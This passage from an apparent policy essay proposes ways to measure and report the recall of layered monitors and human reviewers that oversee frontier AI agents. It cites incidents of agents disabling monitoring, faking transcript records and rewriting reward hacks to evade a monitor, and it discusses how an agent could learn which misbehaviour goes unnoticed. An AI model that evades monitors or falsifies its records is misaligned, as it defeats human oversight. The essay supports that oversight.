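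*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single figure for the whole chain. The developer would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all its agents' activity, including any that no monitor covers, and count how many get past both monitors and people. The Apollo Research team focuses on human reviewers because they are the last check when monitors fail, and because nobody has published a test of how well they do. Other sectors already run such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose correct results the staff don't know.

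The proposed measure needs a tighter definition. Pistillo and colleagues describe it as the share of planted flaws that neither monitors nor people identify. Read literally, this definition gives 9% in the running example, because the monitors flagged all the other cases. But the stated aim is to account for human failures too, and reviewers wrongly dismissed 182 of the flagged cases. Counting those as misses raises the figure to 27.2%. Under the current wording, a developer could publish only the 9% figure and still claim to have followed the proposal.

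Even the system's 27.2% miss rate doesn't show how well the reviewers perform. If the automated layers caught 80% of cases and reviewers upheld 91% of the true flags, the system would also miss 27.2%, but the developer could gain more by improving the monitors than by retraining the reviewers.

Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring the time from an agent's action to the fix, divided into the delays before flagging, review and mitigation. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, which was nearly 90% of the total delay. Under GovAI's measure, which stops at detection, the delay would be about 15 minutes.

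Outsiders can also test specific safety claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this for embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) applies this approach to monitoring with six claims, including that monitors run in every internal deployment setting, that they would detect a rogue internal deployment, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. Trust is a concern because developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

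Evaluators can't test a claim that monitors "would detect" something unless it includes a threshold, such as detecting at least 95% of rogue deployments. To support that claim at 95% confidence, they would need 59 independent tests with no misses, or 93 with one miss.

The GovAI paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that embedded evaluators check coverage, accuracy, and escalation and review separately. METR's embedded assessment at Anthropic shows why coverage needs its own check. It found that the monitoring missed every call to a subagent (an agent that another agent starts) and that changing one software setting made an agent's traffic much less likely to be monitored. Testing the monitor on a file of transcripts would have revealed neither problem.

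| Proposal | Whole-system measures | Measures by stage or layer |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Share of synthetic attacks that reach a person; delay before detection | Coverage by type of deployment; share of reviewed attacks that people escalate |
| Pistillo and colleagues | Share of planted flaws that get past monitors and people; time from action to fix | Each part of the delay; flags that AI agents resolve without a person, by layer |
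| monika_j and Hobbhahn | Whether monitors would detect a rogue deployment | Coverage of every setting; trust in the monitors |
| Charnock and colleagues | Whether detection and review happen in time to prevent serious harm | Coverage, accuracy, escalation and review |

GovAI, Pistillo and colleagues, and Charnock and colleagues don't specifically ask for unique catches or for recall with one layer removed. An evaluator with enough access could measure both, but a developer could follow all three proposals without publishing either.

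### What STARD requires

Medical researchers have a more detailed standard called STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies), a checklist that many journals require for papers on medical tests. The 2015 version has 30 items, and most of them apply to monitors if "patient" is replaced with "case" and "disease" with "misbehaviour".

Researchers reporting on a diagnostic test have to explain how they chose the patients and how they established who had the disease. They must give the cut-off for a positive result and say whether they set it in advance, since choosing it after seeing the results makes a test look better. They must also say whether the people reading the test already knew the diagnosis. A report on a monitoring system would similarly say whether human reviewers saw the monitor's verdict before giving their own.

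STARD requires the results to include a table of test results against true diagnoses, estimates of accuracy with confidence intervals, and the severity of disease among the patients. It also calls for a flow diagram that accounts for everyone who entered the study. In the verification bias example, this diagram would show that only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans had a biopsy. In the running example, it would start with 1,000 bad cases, show 90 lost at the automated layers and 182 at human review, and end with the remaining 728.

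The checklist also covers how researchers planned the sample size, where readers can find the full protocol and who funded the study. A developer that registered its test plan in advance would find it harder to drop a category with embarrassing results.

STARD is a standard for reporting, not performance, so a paper on a very poor test can satisfy every item. It also has gaps when applied to layered monitoring. It covers how each test compares with the diagnosis, but not how often two tests miss the same patients. It has no items for tests that their makers may change every week, or for patients who try to avoid a diagnosis.

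### One combined figure or one for each layer

The best argument for reporting a single combined figure is that safety depends on the combined recall of all the layers. If an agent attacks another company, the harm to that company is the same whichever layer should have raised the alert.

Component recall can also make a useful specialised layer look bad. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Suppose a developer adds a simple rule that raises an alert whenever this happens. If 20 of the 1,000 bad cases in the running example are of this kind, and the existing layers miss all of them, the rule might catch 19. Its component recall would be only 1.9%, but it would raise combined recall from 91% to 92.9%. A near-copy of the language-model monitor would have 90% component recall but add nothing to combined recall.

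Component figures are worth reporting because they show where a fault lies and how much the system depends on one layer. If combined recall fell from 91% to 84% after an update, the developer would have to check each layer to find the cause. A small fall might go unnoticed. If the filter stopped working, combined recall would drop from 91% to 90%, which is within the margin of error of a new test on 1,000 cases, while the filter's component recall would drop from 30% to zero.

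Neither component recall nor combined recall is enough to work out unique catches or leave-one-out recall. Two systems with the same combined recall can perform very differently once their best layer fails, and component recalls of 30% and 90% are consistent with anything from zero to 100 unique catches for the filter. A developer therefore also has to publish something about the overlap. Leave-one-out recall is a good choice because it also shows what recall would be if a layer failed.

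For up to three automated layers, the combined recall, the component recalls and the leave-one-out recalls are together enough to reconstruct the whole overlap. With layers A, B and C, subtracting each leave-one-out figure from combined recall gives the unique catches. The cases that B and C both catch and A misses are then

caught by B and C only = (all catches − all unique catches) − (A's catches − A's unique catches)

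The same calculation works for the other pairs, and the remaining cases are those that all three layers catch. With four layers, a full description takes 15 numbers, but these measures provide only nine. A developer with four or more layers should therefore give independent assessors each layer's verdict on every case.

### A model table

The table below shows how a developer could report the running example, with the filter and monitor in parallel. The developer measures recall on the 1,000 planted cases and counts false alarms in the week of live traffic, which contains a million harmless episodes. The version numbers are invented.

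| Layer | Coverage | Component recall | Stage recall | Unique catches | Recall without the layer | False alarms added per week | 95% interval for recall | Test set and version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 100% | 30% | 30% | 10 | 90% | 4,800 | 27–33% | Set A, 1,000 cases; filter 2.1 |
| Language-model monitor | 100% | 90% | 90% | 610 | 30% | 800 | 88–92% | Set A, 1,000 cases; monitor 5.0 |
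| Human reviewers | 0.6% | Unknown | 80% | Unknown | 91% flagged, none acted on | Unknown | 77–82% (stage recall) | 910 flagged cases from set A; review guide 3 |
| Whole system | 100% | 91% (combined) | 72.8% (end to end) | Not applicable | Not applicable | 5,800 | 89–93% combined; 70–75% end to end | Set A; all versions above; agent model 7 |

A reader should start with the last row and then look down the column for recall without each layer, where the figure of 30% for the monitor stands out. They should then compare each layer's unique catches with the false alarms it adds. The filter does badly here, so the reader would need a second table, with recall for each kind of case, to see whether its few unique catches are serious.

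Of the 5,800 false alarms, 5,600 are raised by only one layer. Both layers flag the other 200, so removing either layer alone would not eliminate them.

Writing "unknown" is better than leaving a cell empty because readers then know that nobody has done the measurement. A report can also give bounds for some unknown values. The reviewers recognised 728 of the 910 cases they saw and never saw the other 90. If they would have given the same verdicts without the alerts, their component recall is between 72.8% and 81.8%, and they could have at most 90 unique catches. Reading those 90 cases at five minutes each would take seven and a half hours, plus time for the harmless cases that the developer would have to mix in to hide which ones were planted.

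At present, most entries in the human row would be "unknown" for real companies. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. They estimate that people at Anthropic read at most about one in a million of the transcripts on its most-used internal platform, compared with 0.6% of episodes in the example.

The 0.6% figure is based on reviewers opening all 5,891 alerts. If they open fewer, the developer should report how many they opened and recalculate end-to-end recall. The table also needs a line for the delay between an action and the response.

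Even 100% coverage can be misleading. In the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research estimated that around 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts, according to Charnock and colleagues. Agents had also faked the recorded commands or results in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. A monitor that read every transcript would have covered 100% of the records but only about 90% of the activity. The developer should therefore say what it counted, and preferably count actions from network or system logs that agents can't edit.

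The report should describe the test set. Anthropic tested a monitor of model training on known reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, and it reliably detected about 90% of them. The company then had a model repeatedly rewrite detected hacks while reading the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of the hacks tested fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically adversarial. Without a description of the test set, a reader who sees only "90%" can't tell which of the two tests produced it.

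The version entry should also list the model behind each monitor and whether the agents run on the same model. If two monitors share a model, the table needs an extra row showing recall with both removed.

### Why a changed filter makes old figures stale

Developers change their monitors often and don't always repeat the tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic occasionally updates filters without evaluating the effect on recall. Changing one layer can also make the figures for the other layers wrong.

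Suppose the developer in the example adjusts the language-model monitor to reduce false alarms, and it now catches 850 of the 1,000 cases instead of 900. If the filter flags 20 of the 50 newly missed cases, its unique catches rise from 10 to 30, even though the filter itself hasn't changed. Combined recall falls to 88%. The filter's component recall is still 30%, but a developer that switched it off based on the old table would lose three percentage points of combined recall instead of one.

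When layers run in series, a looser filter also changes the mix of cases that reach the next layer. If the filter let everything through, the language-model monitor's stage recall would fall from 97% to 90% with no change to the monitor.

Component recall depends only on the layer, the test cases and the agent that produced them, so it stays valid longer than the other measures. If a developer keeps every layer's verdict on every test case, it can rerun only the layer that changed and recalculate the other measures from the saved verdicts. Reviewers would also have to judge any cases that reach them for the first time. A developer that tests only the assembled system has to repeat the whole test after each change.

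Figures can go out of date even if the developer doesn't change any layer, because the agents change. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than it expected. The last row of the model table therefore includes the agent's version. Test cases also become less useful over time. Once a developer has adjusted a monitor to catch the cases it missed, its score on those cases is weak evidence of how well it will catch new ones.

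Independent findings can also describe an older version of the system. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR published its findings on 22 October, but they described the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked the patches. A reader in October therefore knew that the July system had gaps but not whether the current one did.

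Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That is a sensible minimum, but a figure can go out of date the day after publication. As a simple safeguard, the developer could list the versions currently in use and mark any figure measured on a different version as out of date. It could still show the old figures for comparison.

### The risk of helping an adversary

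The obvious objection to such a table is that an adversary could use it. A human attacker could learn that the system relies on one monitor and concentrate on defeating it. An AI agent could learn from its training data which kinds of misbehaviour usually go unnoticed. An agent choosing between unauthorised access and sabotage would benefit from knowing that recall is 98% for the first and 18% for the second.

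This justifies restricting some of the detail, but not all of it. Naming the software setting that hides traffic from the monitor would show an attacker how to disable the most important layer, but reporting that recall would be 30% without that layer would not. Most of the risk comes from publishing prompts, thresholds, unfixed bypasses and recall for named kinds of misbehaviour, so most of the model table can be public.

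A developer could publish a summary and give independent assessors the full tables. The summary would include combined and end-to-end recall, the lowest recall when any single layer fails, the lowest recall for any kind of case, the weekly number of false alarms, and the dates and sample sizes. It would not have to name the critical layer or the weakest category. Assessors would receive each layer's verdict on each case, the test cases, and the details of known bypasses. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a similar division for governments, with companies disclosing the information confidentially to the authorities, publishing it in their transparency reports, or both.

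Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports rather than summaries alone. They acknowledge that a summary takes less work and carries less risk, but argue that readers can't judge the evidence behind it. The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any removal affected the conclusions.

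The evaluator's statement about redactions seems to matter more than the report's length, although a full public table would be easier to scrutinise. A summary is of little use if readers don't know whether the missing material contradicts it. Past arrangements have fallen short of this. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. METR's broader report on risks at several companies had some supporting context removed, and not every omission was marked. OpenAI received a 61-page report on METR and Redwood Research's later test of its monitoring, of which the public version was a post.

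Newer agreements are better in some respects. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research announces that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, and that OpenAI has agreed to let them explain the conditions and limits of their work publicly. Apollo is one of four assessors that OpenAI signed up on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had pledged.

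Restricting the full tables to assessors works only if the assessors can check them. They would have to run some test cases through the live system themselves, because a developer's table could contain honest mistakes or omit a deployment that nobody had connected to the monitors. This can be expensive. In the Hugging Face investigation, on-site work planned for two days took six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. But rerunning a random tenth of the example's test set would take only 100 cases, and if the developer had recorded the wrong verdict for 5% of the test set, the assessors would have more than a 99% chance of finding at least one error.
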